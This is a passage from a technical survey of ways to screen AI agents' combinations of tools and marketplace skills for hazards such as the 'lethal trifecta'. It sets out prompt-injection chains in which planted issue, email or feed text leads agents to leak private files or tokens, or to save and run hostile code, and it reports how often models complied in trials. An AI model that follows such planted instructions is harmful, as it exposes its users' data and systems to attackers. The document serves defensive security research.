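A single match in code or prose is enough to assign a label. The screen then checks pairs of skills for ten forbidden conjunctions, which are sets of capabilities that should not occur together. The researchers based these on Willison's trifecta, two lists of threats to agent skills and older work on Android apps. The table gives the number of skill pairs that matched each conjunction and how many of 20 sampled matches a human auditor judged to be real risks.

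| Pattern | Capabilities required | Pairs flagged | Upheld, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | File read, network out | 33,708 | 2 |
| Environment exfiltration | Environment read, network out | 17,808 | 5 |
| Credential theft | Credential access, network out | 13,568 | 5 |
| Lethal trifecta | Credential access, file read, network out | 6,996 | 5 |
| System reconnaissance | System information, network out | 2,968 | 3 |
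| Privilege escalation | Environment read, process start | 1,176 | 9 |
| Persistent backdoor | File write, process start | 1,022 | 5 |
| Dropper | Network out, file write, process start | 797 | 2 |
| Lateral movement | Credential access, network out, process start | 779 | 2 |
| Reverse shell | Network in, process start | 56 | 1 |

The screen assumes that an agent can use the capabilities of all its skills in one session. With C(s) again standing for the capabilities of skill s, a pair has the union of the two sets:

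C(s₁, s₂) = C(s₁) ∪ C(s₂)

A skill or pair matches a pattern if its set contains every capability in the pattern. The screen first removes all skills that match a pattern alone. It then pairs the remaining skills and flags each pair whose union matches at least one pattern, much as a chemical compatibility chart marks substances that are dangerous to mix. The candidate rate is:

candidate rate = flagged pairs ÷ all pairs of skills that pass alone

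Three of the patterns never add a flagged pair, because every pair that matches one of them also matches a broader pattern. A lethal trifecta always includes data exfiltration and credential theft, lateral movement includes credential theft, and a dropper includes a persistent backdoor. These three patterns only describe a flagged pair more precisely.

### Checking the example agent by hand

The same rules work for tools. Suppose the maintainer labels `read_file` with file read, `save_file` with file write, `send_message` with network out and `run_tests` with process start. `read_issues` gets no label, because none of the eight capabilities describes bringing in text from strangers. No tool matches a pattern alone, so all five enter the pairing stage. Two of the ten pairs match:

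- `read_file` and `send_message` match data exfiltration.
- `save_file` and `run_tests` match persistent backdoor.

The candidate rate is therefore 2 ÷ 10, or 20%. The two flags correspond to this agent's main dangers, leaking private files and running hostile code. No pair that includes `read_issues` matches a forbidden pattern, although a stranger could start either attack through that tool.

*When Safe Skills Collide* deliberately omits a label for untrusted content because it treats such text as the way an attack arrives rather than as a capability. Its version of the lethal trifecta replaces untrusted content with credential access. The screen therefore gives the same output whether the issue tracker is open to the public or only to trusted colleagues. The flags are still useful in the second case, because private data can leak by accident, but the maintainer can't tell from them which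 agent needs attention first. A ninth label for untrusted content would help.

The union rule also hides some hazards, because a set records whether a capability is present but not how many tools have it. Two tools that can both write to the same file have the same union as one such tool, so no pattern of this kind can detect that one might overwrite what the other wrote.

### Results for 1,520 skills

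The researchers ran the screen on 1,520 skills from the ClawHub marketplace. Of these, 869 matched a forbidden pattern on their own. The remaining 651 form 211,575 pairs (651 × 650 ÷ 2). The screen flagged 47,075 of those pairs, a candidate rate of 22.25%.

A skill passes the individual check if the text search finds no forbidden set of capabilities in it, but it could still be harmful. Many useful skills both read files and use the network, so failing the check does not mean a skill is malicious. The first step removed 57% of the skills, so the candidate rate excludes every pair containing one of them. Users may well install these skills, which could also be dangerous in combination with others.

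### How many flags are real

To estimate how many flags were false alarms, the researchers audited a sample of 200 matches, 20 for each of the ten patterns. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, first judged each match. A human auditor then saw both judgements and made the final decision. A match counted as valid if both skills had the required capabilities and the risk was plausible. The auditor rejected matches where a skill only mentioned a capability, or where the capabilities were real but no plausible use would lead to harm.

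The auditor upheld 39 of the 200 matches, or 19.5%. But the sample gave each pattern equal weight, while data exfiltration matches are about 600 times as common as reverse shell matches. Weighting each pattern by its number of matches gives 18.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.3% to 27.4%.

The 18.2% is a share of pair-pattern matches, not of pairs. Because one pair can match several patterns, the 47,075 flagged pairs produced 78,878 matches. The two shares can differ. Suppose a screen flags four pairs, of which one is a real hazard with three valid matches and the other three are false alarms with one match each. Three of the six matches are valid (50%), but only one of the four flagged pairs is a real hazard (25%).

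Applying 18.2% to all 78,878 matches gives about 14,356 valid ones. Each dangerous pair has at least one valid match, so by this estimate at most 6.78% of the 211,575 pairs are dangerous. If each pair's matches were either all valid or all invalid, and pairs with many matches were no more likely to be dangerous than others, the share would be 18.2% of 22.25%, or 4.05%. The true figure could be even lower if the valid matches cluster in pairs that match several patterns. To settle this, an auditor would have to judge every match for each sampled pair.

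The confidence interval also doesn't account for any bias in the auditor's judgement. The two models agreed on 159 matches, and the auditor accepted their verdict every time. Either the models are very reliable when they agree, or seeing their answers influenced the auditor. The study had no second human auditor and no blind check, so it can't distinguish these explanations. The models disagreed on the other 41, mostly because GPT-5.5 counted more matches as risks. It labelled 52 of the 200 matches valid, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled 21 valid. The result therefore depends a good deal on how plausible a risk must be for a judge to accept it.

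### What weak labels do to the result

The researchers also checked the labels themselves. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 label 50 skills again and measured its agreement with the text search using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that two labellers agree no more often than by chance, and 1 means that they always agree. The average over the eight capabilities was 0.17, which counts as slight agreement on a commonly used scale. Network out had the highest value (0.50), while file read had 0.03. For example, if both labellers gave the file-read label to 46% of skills, they would agree on about 50% of skills by chance, and on about 52% with a kappa of 0.03.

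One cannot tell from kappa which labeller was wrong, but the text search clearly made some mistakes. For instance, it can count the phrase "no API keys needed" as evidence of credential access. Such errors can raise or lower the candidate rate. A missing label can hide a dangerous pair, while a false label can cause a pair to be flagged wrongly or make a skill fail on its own, which removes all its pairs from the count.

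The audit reduces the problem of false labels, because the auditor rejected matches that rested on them. It doesn't address missing labels, because the sample came only from flagged pairs and nobody examined the other 164,500. The researchers describe 22.25% as an upper limit on the share of risky pairs, but that holds only if the text search rarely overlooks a capability and the ten patterns cover the hazards that matter.

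### Why one label drives most flags

Network out is the most common capability, appearing in 70.5% of the 1,520 skills and in seven of the ten patterns. Without the network-out detector, the candidate rate would fall by 92%.

The way the screen selects skills strengthens this effect. Network out forms a forbidden pair with each of four other capabilities: file read, environment read, credential access and system information. A skill with network out can pass alone only if it has none of those four. The 651 remaining skills therefore include one group that can send data and a separate group that can read data worth sending, and the screen flags every pair with one skill from each group.

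The number of these flags is the product of the group sizes. The reported results are consistent with 212 skills that can send data and 159 that can read files, since 212 × 159 = 33,708, the exact number of data-exfiltration pairs. In a pool like that, giving one harmless skill a false network label would create 159 false data-exfiltration flags. Such mistakes are easy to make because the detector responds to any web address, so a link to a manual may be enough to trigger the label.

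The same thing could happen with the example agent. If the code for `read_issues` contained the tracker's web address, the tool would get the network-out label. The screen would then flag the pair of `read_file` and `read_issues` for data exfiltration, raising the candidate rate from 20% to 30%. This flag would be for sending files to the tracker, although `read_issues` only fetches issues from it. The screen would still miss the real problem with `read_issues`, which is that strangers can write what it returns.

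The text search and the model nevertheless agreed most on the "network out" label. The data exfiltration pattern depends equally on the "file read" label, on which they hardly agreed at all. This may help explain why the auditor upheld only 2 of the pattern's 20 matches. Better file-read labels could therefore remove many false alarms without changing the patterns.

### When a coarse screen is worth running

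A screen with many false alarms can still be useful if it is fast and a person or a stricter program checks what it flags. SkillReact's check takes less than a millisecond when a user adds a skill. Li and colleagues' tag matching took 3.3 seconds for 1,062 skills, while their stricter method took 97.6 seconds.

Checking the flags takes the most time. If each match takes ten minutes to check and 18.2% are valid, a reviewer finds a real risk about every 55 minutes. The maintainer of the example project could check both of its flags in 20 minutes, which is little time to spend to avoid leaking a database password. Checking all 78,878 matches in the ClawHub sample would take about 13,000 hours, so a marketplace needs a further automatic filter. It could also start with the patterns that the auditor upheld most often, such as privilege escalation (9 of 20), although samples this small give only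 a rough ranking.

A coarse screen is less suitable for blocking skills automatically. *When Safe Skills Collide* proposes a checker that blocks a new skill if it completes a pattern rated critical and warns the user about less severe patterns. The auditor upheld at most 5 of 20 matches for any critical pattern, so at least three quarters of those blocks would probably be mistaken. False warnings would do less harm, but users who see too many may stop reading them.

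The checker's main test can also miss dangerous pairs because it looks only for patterns that the installed skills do not already match as a group. The example agent already matches data exfiltration through `read_file` and `send_message`. If the maintainer added a second messaging tool, the test would allow it without a warning, even though it adds another way to leak private files. The checker's second mode would catch this because it compares the new tool with each installed one and lists every matching pair.

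## Tracing data and instructions from one tool to another

Two tools can match a forbidden pattern even though nothing dangerous can pass between them. Suppose the maintainer replaces `send_message` with a tool that can only post "tests passed" or "tests failed" to a fixed address. The new tool still needs the network-out label, so SkillReact's rules would flag it together with `read_file`. But the agent can't use it to send a password, because the agent doesn't write the message. Two capabilities form a path only if the agent can see what the first tool returns and can choose what the second one receives. Flow tracing looks for such paths before anyone runs the agent.

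### Toxic flow analysis

Invariant Labs (2025) introduced toxic flow analysis in July 2025, a month after the security company Snyk announced that it was buying the firm. The analysis first builds a flow graph of the sequences in which an agent could use its tools. The graph records how trustworthy each tool's output is, how sensitive its data are and whether an attacker could use the tool to send data out. The analysis then identifies and scores the sequences that would break security. Snyk Labs calls the method hybrid because it can combine the agent's configuration with data recorded while the agent runs.

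An early version appeared in a scanner called MCP-scan, which Snyk now offers as Agent Scan. Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* lists two toxic flows that the scanner can report:

- A data leak flow is the lethal trifecta, with a "public sink" as the tool that can send information to an attacker or publish it.
- A destructive flow needs a tool that returns untrusted content and a tool that can do irreversible damage, such as deleting a file or sending money.

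The example agent has a data leak flow because it has the full trifecta. `save_file` can permanently overwrite a file, so it probably forms a destructive flow with `read_issues`. Unlike SkillReact, the scanner accounts for untrusted content, but it doesn't report accidental leaks because both types of flow require untrusted content.

The labels depend heavily on how tool makers describe their tools, so an incomplete description could hide a flow. According to Snyk, Agent Scan retrieves tool names and descriptions from each MCP server and sends them to Snyk's service for analysis. It does not store or log the contents or results of tool calls. To get descriptions from a server on the user's own machine, the scanner must start that server by running whatever command the configuration file contains. Snyk recommends scanning untrusted configurations in an isolated environment.

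The two definitions require a set of tools to have certain labels, but they don't require evidence that data can pass from one tool to the next, so the scanner's warnings are closer to a label check than to a traced path. Thoughtworks' *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025) describes the technique as an early-stage way to find potentially unsafe data paths for further investigation.

### Capability summaries and the four handoff conditions

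KnotScryer, the program that Li and colleagues built, is the stricter method that left 13 candidates among the popular ClawHub skills. It does require evidence for each step of a path. It first reads a skill's header, written instructions and scripts, and produces a capability summary with six parts:

- ports, which are the skill's inputs and outputs, each with a data type, a sensitivity level and an origin
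- operations, which are the actions the skill offers and their parameters
- effects, such as sending data over a network, with a note of whether they need authorisation
- context exposure, which records whether data appear in the agent's context, its working folder, an outside service or stored state
- trust boundaries, where data cross between local, third-party, internet and stored sources
- evidence, which gives the file, the passage and a confidence score for each claim

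KnotScryer then builds a graph of all the skills. It draws an edge from an output port *o* of one skill to an input port *i* of another only if four conditions hold:

handoff(o, i) ⇔ Compatible(o, i) ∧ Observable(o) ∧ Controllable(i) ∧ Evidenced(o, i)

*Compatible* means the second skill can accept the first one's type of data. A fixed table lists the permitted conversions, such as using a web address as text. *Observable* means the agent can see the output, for example because the skill returns it or saves it in the working folder. Data kept in a skill's private storage are not observable. *Controllable* means the agent can supply the input, whether as a command, a message or a file. *Evidenced* means the summaries support the claims of observability and controllability with passages from both skills.

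An edge shows that a channel exists, but the agent may not use it. To keep the graph manageable, KnotScryer compares only ports with compatible types and limits the number of edges from each output, giving priority to those that lead to dangerous effects. Among the 1,062 popular skills, only 1.48% of the port pairs with compatible types met the other conditions.

### Four policies and a search

Most handoffs are harmless, such as passing a document to a tool that summarises it. KnotScryer therefore searches the graph for paths that break one of four policies.

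| Policy | Where tracking starts | Forbidden destination | What makes the path safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | Private or secret data, or data derived from them | An unauthorised network send or other outside destination | Sanitisation, declassification or explicit authorisation |
| Indirect prompt injection | Content from the internet or a third party | The agent's context or the execution of its task | Sanitisation or isolation from the context |
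| Code execution propagation | Code or commands | A command line or the execution of the agent's task | Explicit authorisation |
| Fact poisoning | Manipulative content | Memory, settings or other lasting state | Sanitisation or permission to write |

Sanitisation removes the dangerous part of the data, and declassification marks data as no longer secret.

The search carries a policy state along each path. Under the data exfiltration policy, a path begins in the state *Initial* and moves to *Tracking* when it reaches a private output. It moves to *Propagation* when the data reach an input that the agent controls, and to *Violation* when they reach an unauthorised network send. If the path meets one of the safeguards in the table, or the data stay in private storage, the state becomes *Safe* and the search abandons that branch.

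Each path also records the skill and port where the data originated. Two paths can reach the same messaging skill from different sources, and the search keeps them separate because the user may need to fix them in different places. The search stops at a maximum path length and after a set number of candidates for each policy, so the number of chains that KnotScryer reports depends partly on these limits and doesn't measure how common dangerous combinations are.

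KnotScryer then runs two checks. In the first, it places an artificial marker at the start of a candidate path and replays the marker's movement to the end, dropping the candidate if a safeguard stops the marker on the way. The replay follows the path saved from the graph and does not run the skills, so it can't detect a mistake in a capability summary.

In the second check, a language model judges whether the chain makes sense as a single task. It considers whether the agent could understand the first skill's output, whether a plausible task would trigger the next skill, and whether the handoffs belong together. The model can confirm or downgrade a chain but cannot add one.

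### A path through the example agent

KnotScryer analyses skills, but its conditions also apply to tools. For example, if a stranger files an issue with hostile code disguised as a test for a supposed bug, the code's path runs from `read_issues` to `save_file` to `run_tests`.

| Condition | From `read_issues` to `save_file` | From `save_file` to `run_tests` |
|---|---|---|
| Compatible | Text from an issue can become text in a file | The test program can run a saved test file |
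| Observable | The host puts the issue in the context | The file is in the project, where the agent can read it |
| Controllable | The agent chooses what to save | The agent can change the files that the test program runs |
| Evidenced | The descriptions of both tools support the handoff | The description or code must show that `run_tests` executes project files |

The search can fail at the last cell because `run_tests` only starts the test program and so may take no arguments. If its summary lists no inputs, the graph has no edge to `run_tests` and the search misses the path. If the summary lists the project folder as an input, tracking under the code execution policy starts at the code in the issue and reaches a violation at `run_tests`.

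Li and colleagues found a real pair of this kind on ClawHub. One skill inspects projects and issues on the code-hosting site GitLab, and the other installs and runs a project. When the agent used the first skill to look at a GitLab project, instructions in a public issue consistently led it to run a project that the attacker had chosen.

For the leak through `send_message`, data exfiltration tracking starts at `read_file`, because the issues are public. The contents of a private file are text that the agent can see and put in a message, so the path reaches a violation. If the maintainer replaces `send_message` with the tool that has two fixed messages, the input is no longer controllable and the path disappears.

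The stranger's instruction follows a separate path, from `read_issues` into the agent's task, which the prompt injection policy covers. KnotScryer could therefore flag `read_file` and `send_message` even in an agent that never reads strangers' text. A screener has to combine the two paths to detect that a stranger could cause the leak.

Explicit authorisation ends a path in both examples. When the host asks the maintainer to approve each test run, the search counts the path as safe, even if the maintainer approves requests without reading them.

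### Trials of the 612 chains

Li and colleagues ran KnotScryer on 13,598 skills that ClawHub had marked clean in May 2026, and it reported 612 chains. They tested every chain with three agent frameworks and three models. In each trial, they planted text in a source that the first skill reads, such as a web page or an inbox, and gave the agent a general task that called only for the first skill. A trial succeeded if the agent then ran the skill at the end of the chain.

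| Framework | GLM-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | 92.2% | 65.0% | 82.8% |
| OpenClaw | 71.7% | 92.3% | 51.1% |
| OpenCode | 93.0% | 68.0% | 96.9% |

The average over the nine combinations was 79.2%. Few chains depended on a single framework. With GLM-5.1, 62.6% of chains worked on all three frameworks and 0.5% worked on none. With the other two models, 36–38% worked on all three and at most 2.8% worked on none.

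OpenClaw had the lowest average. The researchers attribute this to a gateway that handles some skill calls and blocks certain network requests. The gateway can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out far more chains on OpenClaw than on the other frameworks. The framework and the model evidently interact, so results from one combination don't reliably predict results from another.

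The agent had up to two attempts at each chain and needed only one success. The researchers call their rates lower bounds because more attempts would make more chains work at least once. However, the risk in a single attempt is lower than 79.2% unless a second attempt never helps. If the two attempts are independent, the average success rate per attempt is between 54% (if all the chains are equally easy to exploit) and 79% (if each chain either always works or never does).

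The planted text may also have made the attacks easier. If it named the final skill, as the phishing email did in the Outlook trial, the 79.2% applies to attackers who know the agent's set-up. Other attackers would have to guess a skill's name, or ask for an action and hope that some skill can perform it.

As a control, the researchers removed the sending skill and repeated the Outlook trial, and the agent refused to send the data. This shows that the attack required that skill, but it is a weak test of how agents behave in general, because the email contained a request for a skill that no longer existed.

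### What a single-skill scanner catches

Cisco's Skill Scanner, which examines skills one at a time, labelled every skill safe in 84 of the 612 chains (13.7%). It labelled at least one skill unsafe in 522 chains, and its labels for the remaining six were incomplete. A user who refused every skill it flagged would therefore have avoided about 85% of the chains without analysing combinations.

That policy could exclude many useful skills that are safe in the user's set, since a scanner may flag those too. A warning about one skill also doesn't identify which other skill makes it dangerous. But the 84 chains are the best evidence for what combination analysis adds, because neither ClawHub's review nor Cisco's scanner gave any reason to reject the individual skills in them.

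### How much the handoff conditions help

With GLM-5.1, the 612 chains succeeded in 85.6% of tests, compared with 16.5% for the crude tag matching and 18.2% for a second baseline, graph-only, which connects any output to any input of a compatible type. The comparison exaggerates KnotScryer's advantage because the baseline samples came from the 1,062 popular skills, while the 612 chains came from the full collection and had also passed the language model's audit.

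A fairer comparison uses only the popular skills. All 13 of KnotScryer's candidates worked on at least one framework. The share was between 41% and 49% for tag matching and between 44% and 55% for graph-only, depending on how much the successes on the three frameworks overlapped. By this measure, KnotScryer's candidates were about twice as likely to work, rather than five times.

The sample of tag matches also suggests how much KnotScryer misses. If all tag matches worked on Hermes at the same rate as those in the sample, about 338,000 would work there, compared with KnotScryer's 13 chains.

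To measure the effect of each condition, Li and colleagues reran the analysis on the popular skills with one condition removed at a time. Without the observable condition, the number of candidates rose from 13 to 126, and their average success rate was 40.0%. One false path started from a security scanner that writes its results to a log that never appears in the agent's context. Without the controllable condition, there were 103 candidates, with a success rate of 33.2%. One of these ended in a skill that needs a login token the agent cannot supply.

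The researchers compare both rates with the 85.6% for the full collection and conclude that the conditions are indispensable. The conditions do remove many false alarms. But the two rates amount to about 50 working chains per framework (40.0% of 126) and about 34 (33.2% of 103), while the complete method can find at most 13, so each condition also removed real dangers. One possible reason is that an agent with general access to files can open data that a summary marks as private.

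A marketplace that can check only a few chains by hand may find 13 good candidates more useful than 126 of mixed quality. The maintainer of the example project, who has only a few tools, would do better to loosen the conditions and check the extra flags. Nobody can list every exploitable chain among thousands of skills, so the researchers make no claim about what share of them KnotScryer finds.

### Shared files and borrowed decisions

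KnotScryer focuses on data that pass through the agent. *Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) adds channels that connect skills directly. In its example, a backup skill copies login keys into a shared folder, and a debugging skill uploads recent files from that folder to a public clipboard service. An attacker only has to get the agent to run one after the other, and the agent never needs to see the keys.

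Their scanner compares a new skill with the ones the user has already installed. Its composite analysis connects two skills if one writes a file or environment variable that the other reads, or if one calls the other by name. An environment variable is a named setting that programs on the same machine can share. For shared files and variables, the scanner also follows the data into the receiving script to check whether it becomes part of a command, an instruction or the address of a network request.

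Another part of the analysis looks for handoffs that involve no shared file. In a target handoff, one skill's output determines what another acts on, as when a cleaner lists files and a purge tool then overwrites them. In a decision handoff, one skill's verdict replaces a check that another skill should have made. Decision handoffs include the misplaced trust that Xie and colleagues studied. KnotScryer's four policies start from private data, untrusted content, code or manipulative text, so they could easily miss an approval that is mistaken but not malicious.

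The scanner finds some of these links with fixed rules, for example by looking for a skill that lists targets and another that changes permissions. A language model then proposes further links. Seven rules turn the resulting graph into candidates, following paths of up to six links. Finally, a model checks each candidate path against four conditions:

1. Each skill really produces the value or claim in question.
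2. The next skill uses it to choose a target, grant permission or decide what to do.
3. The agent can carry it between them in normal use, without the user choosing the value.
4. The last action goes beyond what the user authorised.

The model must support each answer with quotations from the skills' files. The program discards any quotation it can't find there, and rejects an accepted candidate that has no evidence left.

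On SCR-Bench, a public set of test cases for skill combinations, the scanner found 665 of 668 risky sets and wrongly flagged 9 of the 657 others. A language model that read the same skills without a graph found 657 of the risky sets but wrongly flagged 362 of the others. The graph and the final check therefore helped mainly by reducing false alarms.

A smaller test on 485 sets measured the contributions of the rules and the model separately. The fixed rules alone found 146 of 267 risky sets and raised no false alarms. They found almost all the cases where one skill's output, such as a list of files, steered another, but none where the agent mistook advice for authorisation. Recognising that a sentence sounds like permission evidently takes a model. With the model's proposed links, the scanner found 99.2% of the risky sets and flagged 7.0% of the clean ones. The final check reduced those figures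 to 95.4% and 2.4%.

These scores may be too optimistic for real use. About half the sets in SCR-Bench are risky, and the kinds of handoff that the scanner looks for closely match the benchmark's own categories. Gandhi and colleagues also ran the scanner on 1,587 skills from popular GitHub repositories, which form about 1.26 million pairs. It led to just two confirmed combinations:

- A skill that retrieves old conversations and one that posts to the chat service Slack. A stranger's instruction from a GitHub issue can sit in a saved conversation until the agent retrieves it, and then cause the agent to post a message. GPT-5.2-Codex did so in 2 of 12 runs and GLM-5 in 7 of 12.
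- A skill that monitors news feeds and one that tests connections using a login token. A web address in a feed can lead the agent to send the token to an attacker. This worked in 5 of 12 runs with GPT-5.2-Codex and 6 of 12 with GLM-5.

None of the four skills had triggered a finding on its own. In the first case, the skills shared no file and neither called the other, so the link between them came only from the language model. The audited results of *When Safe Skills Collide* would suggest far more than two findings, but that audit accepted any plausible risk, while Gandhi and colleagues required evidence for every link. The two studies also drew their skills from different places. Nobody has labelled all the dangerous pairs in the scanned collection, so the scanner may have missed some.

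### Guards in an agent's own code

Besides installed skills, an agent may have tools built into its host program. A developer with access to that program's source code can trace data more precisely than a scanner that reads descriptions. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) presents AgentSecGraph, a program that does this tracing. It starts from each sensitive operation, such as running a command, and works backwards to find out whether an input to the agent could influence that operation. It also looks for guards, such as a list of permitted commands.

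Cui illustrates the difference with three tools that execute a command. The first runs whatever the agent supplies. The second replaces the agent's text with a constant before running it. The third runs only commands on an approved list. A screen that labels operations would treat all three alike, although the agent's input can't affect what the second runs and can do less harm through the third.

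AgentSecGraph found 23,866 sensitive operations in 67 agent projects. For 41.15% of them, it found evidence that an input could influence the operation, and for 12.88% it found a possible guard. These figures describe only the code that AgentSecGraph could interpret and don't measure the share of operations that are dangerous. The method is weakest where one tool passes work to another. It traced an input to 84.14% of the operations that write files, but to only 11.28% of calls to external tools and 1.87% of browser actions.

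Cui also reproduced 22 sensitive behaviours in controlled tests. One was a confirmed vulnerability and one was still awaiting disclosure. Cui didn't count the other 20 as vulnerabilities because they had protections or limits on their use. The cases were not a random sample, so they don't give a false-alarm rate for the whole collection, but they do suggest checking a traced path for such protections or limits before treating it as a flaw.

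In nine further cases, AgentSecGraph's record kept 91.1% of the relevant security details, compared with 20.0% for a record of the operation alone and 40.0% for a simpler graph. Much of this difference follows from the design, because the two simpler records cannot represent a guard. The test measures how much a reviewer can see, not how many vulnerabilities the program finds.

### Flows that static tracing cannot see

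All these methods can miss a connection that appears only when the agent runs. Gandhi and colleagues match file and environment variable names as they appear in the code. If one script builds a file name from today's date and another opens the newest file in the folder, the fixed rules have no common name to match, though the language model may still propose the link. Gandhi and colleagues also trace data only in Python, JavaScript and shell scripts.

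Tools can also affect each other through an outside service. Suppose `send_message` posts a log to a chat channel, and an automated service copies the channel's messages into the issue tracker. `read_issues` may return the same text a week later, in a new session. The connection doesn't appear in either tool's code. Li and colleagues leave such external state to future work, along with environment variables and shared file paths that bypass the agent.

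Some code may not exist yet when the screener runs. An agent can register new tools while it is running, which Cui lists as one reason AgentSecGraph's evidence may be incomplete. Instructions can also arrive after screening. In a check of 52 skills, the scanner from *Scan Before You Install* missed one of nine known vulnerabilities because a skill manager downloaded text during installation, so the text was not in the files the scanner read. The agent then followed that text as standing instructions in later sessions.

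## Combinations of three or more components

SkillReact checks skills two at a time, so it can miss a danger that appears only when an agent has a third. Take the attack in which a stranger steals the maintainer's private data. It requires `read_issues`, `read_file` and `send_message`, which supply the three parts of the lethal trifecta, and no two of them are enough:

- With `read_issues` and `read_file`, a stranger's issue can make the agent open a private file, but the agent has no way to send the contents out.
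- With `read_issues` and `send_message`, a stranger can make the agent send a message, but the agent can't open a private file to put in it.
- With `read_file` and `send_message`, the agent can send a private file out, but no stranger can tell it to.

SkillReact's rules flag the last pair because it can still leak data by accident. Whether a set of tools is safe therefore depends on which outcome the screener wants to rule out. If the goal is to rule out theft by a stranger, all three pairs are safe but the triple is not.

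### Capability hypergraphs

In an ordinary graph, each arrow runs from one point to one other point, so a single arrow can't show that an outcome requires several things at once. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, instead uses a directed hypergraph, in which an arrow can start from several points. A capability hypergraph H = (V, E) has two parts:

- V is a finite set of capabilities, including those that an agent gains only by combining others.
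- E is a set of arcs (S, T), where S and T are sets of capabilities with no member in common. An agent that has everything in S also gains everything in T.

For the theft, V needs five members: strangers' text (u), private files (p), an outward channel (o), private data that the agent has gathered for a stranger (g), and the theft itself (x). Two arcs connect them:

{u, p} → {g}

{g, o} → {x}

The closure of a starting set A, written cl(A), is everything an agent could reach from A. It is the smallest set C that contains A and satisfies the following condition for every arc from S to T: if S ⊆ C, then T ⊆ C. The computation starts with A, adds the results of each arc whose preconditions are all present, and repeats this step until nothing changes.

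| Tools | Starting set | Closure | Theft possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_issues`, `read_file` | {u, p} | {u, p, g} | No |
| `read_issues`, `send_message` | {u, o} | {u, o} | No |
| `read_file`, `send_message` | {p, o} | {p, o} | No |
| All three | {u, p, o} | {u, p, o, g, x} | Yes |

For the triple, the first round adds g and the second adds x. Neither arc has more than two preconditions, but the attack requires three tools because the output of one arc is a precondition of the other.

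The closure assumes that the agent takes every available step, so it identifies candidate hazards, which may not occur in practice. Somebody also has to supply the arcs. A screener could take some of them from the handoffs that a tool such as KnotScryer finds, but the closure will miss any hazard whose arc is absent.

### Two safe sets with an unsafe union

Let F be the set of forbidden capabilities, which here contains only x. A set A is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden:

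cl(A) ∩ F = ∅

Spera's central theorem is that the union of two safe sets can be unsafe. The proof is a single example in which the only arc is {a, b} → {f} and f is forbidden. An agent with only a or only b cannot use the arc, so {a} and {b} are each safe, but an agent with both gains f. Similarly, `read_issues` and `read_file` are safe together and `send_message` is safe alone, but the combination of all three is unsafe.

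The failure requires an arc with at least two preconditions. If every arc had just one, a chain from a single starting capability would lead to anything a combined agent could reach. Whichever set contained that capability could reach the same result alone, so checking the sets separately would be enough.

Every subset of a safe set is safe, because removing capabilities cannot make a new arc usable. An unsafe set therefore stays unsafe whatever the user adds to it.

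The arcs also show which combinations are dangerous, unlike the similar theorem in *Runaway Reaction*. Spera acknowledges that the effect was already known in logic and computer security, where Daryl McCullough had shown in the 1980s that connecting two secure systems can produce an insecure one.

### What is fast to compute and what is slow

A computer can check one set quickly by keeping a count of each arc's missing preconditions. When a capability joins the set, the computer lowers the count for every arc that needs it. When a count reaches zero, the computer adds that arc's results to the set. With n capabilities, m arcs and at most k preconditions per arc, the time grows in proportion to n + mk.

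The maintainer could therefore check all 26 combinations of the example agent's tools in an instant. Suppose the hypergraph also covers the attack in which a stranger's issue gets the agent to save hostile code and run it. Seven combinations are then unsafe. Two of these are minimal unsafe sets, meaning that removing any one tool makes them safe:

- `read_issues`, `read_file` and `send_message`
- `read_issues`, `save_file` and `run_tests`

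The other five contain one or both of these triples plus further tools. All ten pairs are safe from both attacks.

A screener can find a minimal unsafe set inside a larger unsafe one by removing the tools one at a time and putting back any tool whose removal makes the set safe. This takes one closure computation per tool. Listing every minimal unsafe set can take far longer because there may be many. An agent with 20 tools for each part of the trifecta has 20³ = 8,000 minimal unsafe sets. If a hazard required one tool of each of 20 kinds, and the agent had two of each kind, its 40 tools would form 2²⁰ minimal unsafe sets, or more than a million.

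Spera states as a theorem the stronger result that deciding whether a set B is a minimal unsafe set, given B, a hypergraph and a forbidden set F, is coNP-complete. The class coNP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "no" has a proof that a computer can check quickly. The coNP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and nobody knows a fast method for any of them.

However, the definition of a minimal unsafe set gives a fast way to check whether B is one. A computer can check that B is unsafe, then check that removing any one member makes it safe. If B has b members, this takes at most b + 1 closure computations, so the theorem can't be true as stated unless P = NP, which most researchers doubt. The hard problems are listing all the minimal unsafe sets and finding the smallest one. Finding the smallest is NP-hard because a fast method for it would also solve the hitting set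 problem, a standard hard problem, once that problem is written as a hypergraph.

Spera suggests listing the minimal unsafe sets once, in advance, and then checking whether a new group of agents or tools contains one of them. Computing the closure is fast enough to give a simple verdict of safe or unsafe without the list. The list is more useful for showing a user which tools to keep apart.

### The same rules in Datalog

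Spera (2026), in *Capability Safety as Datalog*, proves that capability hypergraphs are equivalent to a simple form of Datalog, a database language made of if–then rules. Each arc becomes a rule:

has(u) ∧ has(p) ⇒ has(g)

The agent's own capabilities are the starting facts, and a set of capabilities is unsafe if the rules derive a forbidden fact from it. The translation works in both directions and preserves closures and minimal unsafe sets.

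The equivalence lets screeners use methods from decades of database research. One such method updates earlier results after a change instead of recomputing them from scratch. Spera applies it to a map of the capabilities that an agent could safely acquire next. Rebuilding the map takes time proportional to the number of capabilities multiplied by n + mk. For an update, the number of capabilities in that formula is replaced by the number of conclusions that the change affects, which may be just one. Updating saves less time on a plain safety check, which takes only one closure computation.

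Datalog systems can also trace a conclusion back to the facts that produced it. A warning could then name the three tools that together make a theft possible, rather than only reporting that the agent is unsafe.

The proof also shows a limit of the model. In this form of Datalog, a new fact can add conclusions but never remove any, so adding a capability can never make an unsafe set safe. A screener therefore can't represent a filter or an approval step as another tool, and must instead delete the arcs that the filter or step blocks.

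For the same reason, the model cannot represent an agent giving up a capability. Meta's example of an agent that loses its ability to communicate partway through a session would therefore count as unsafe.

### An older safety problem with no general solution

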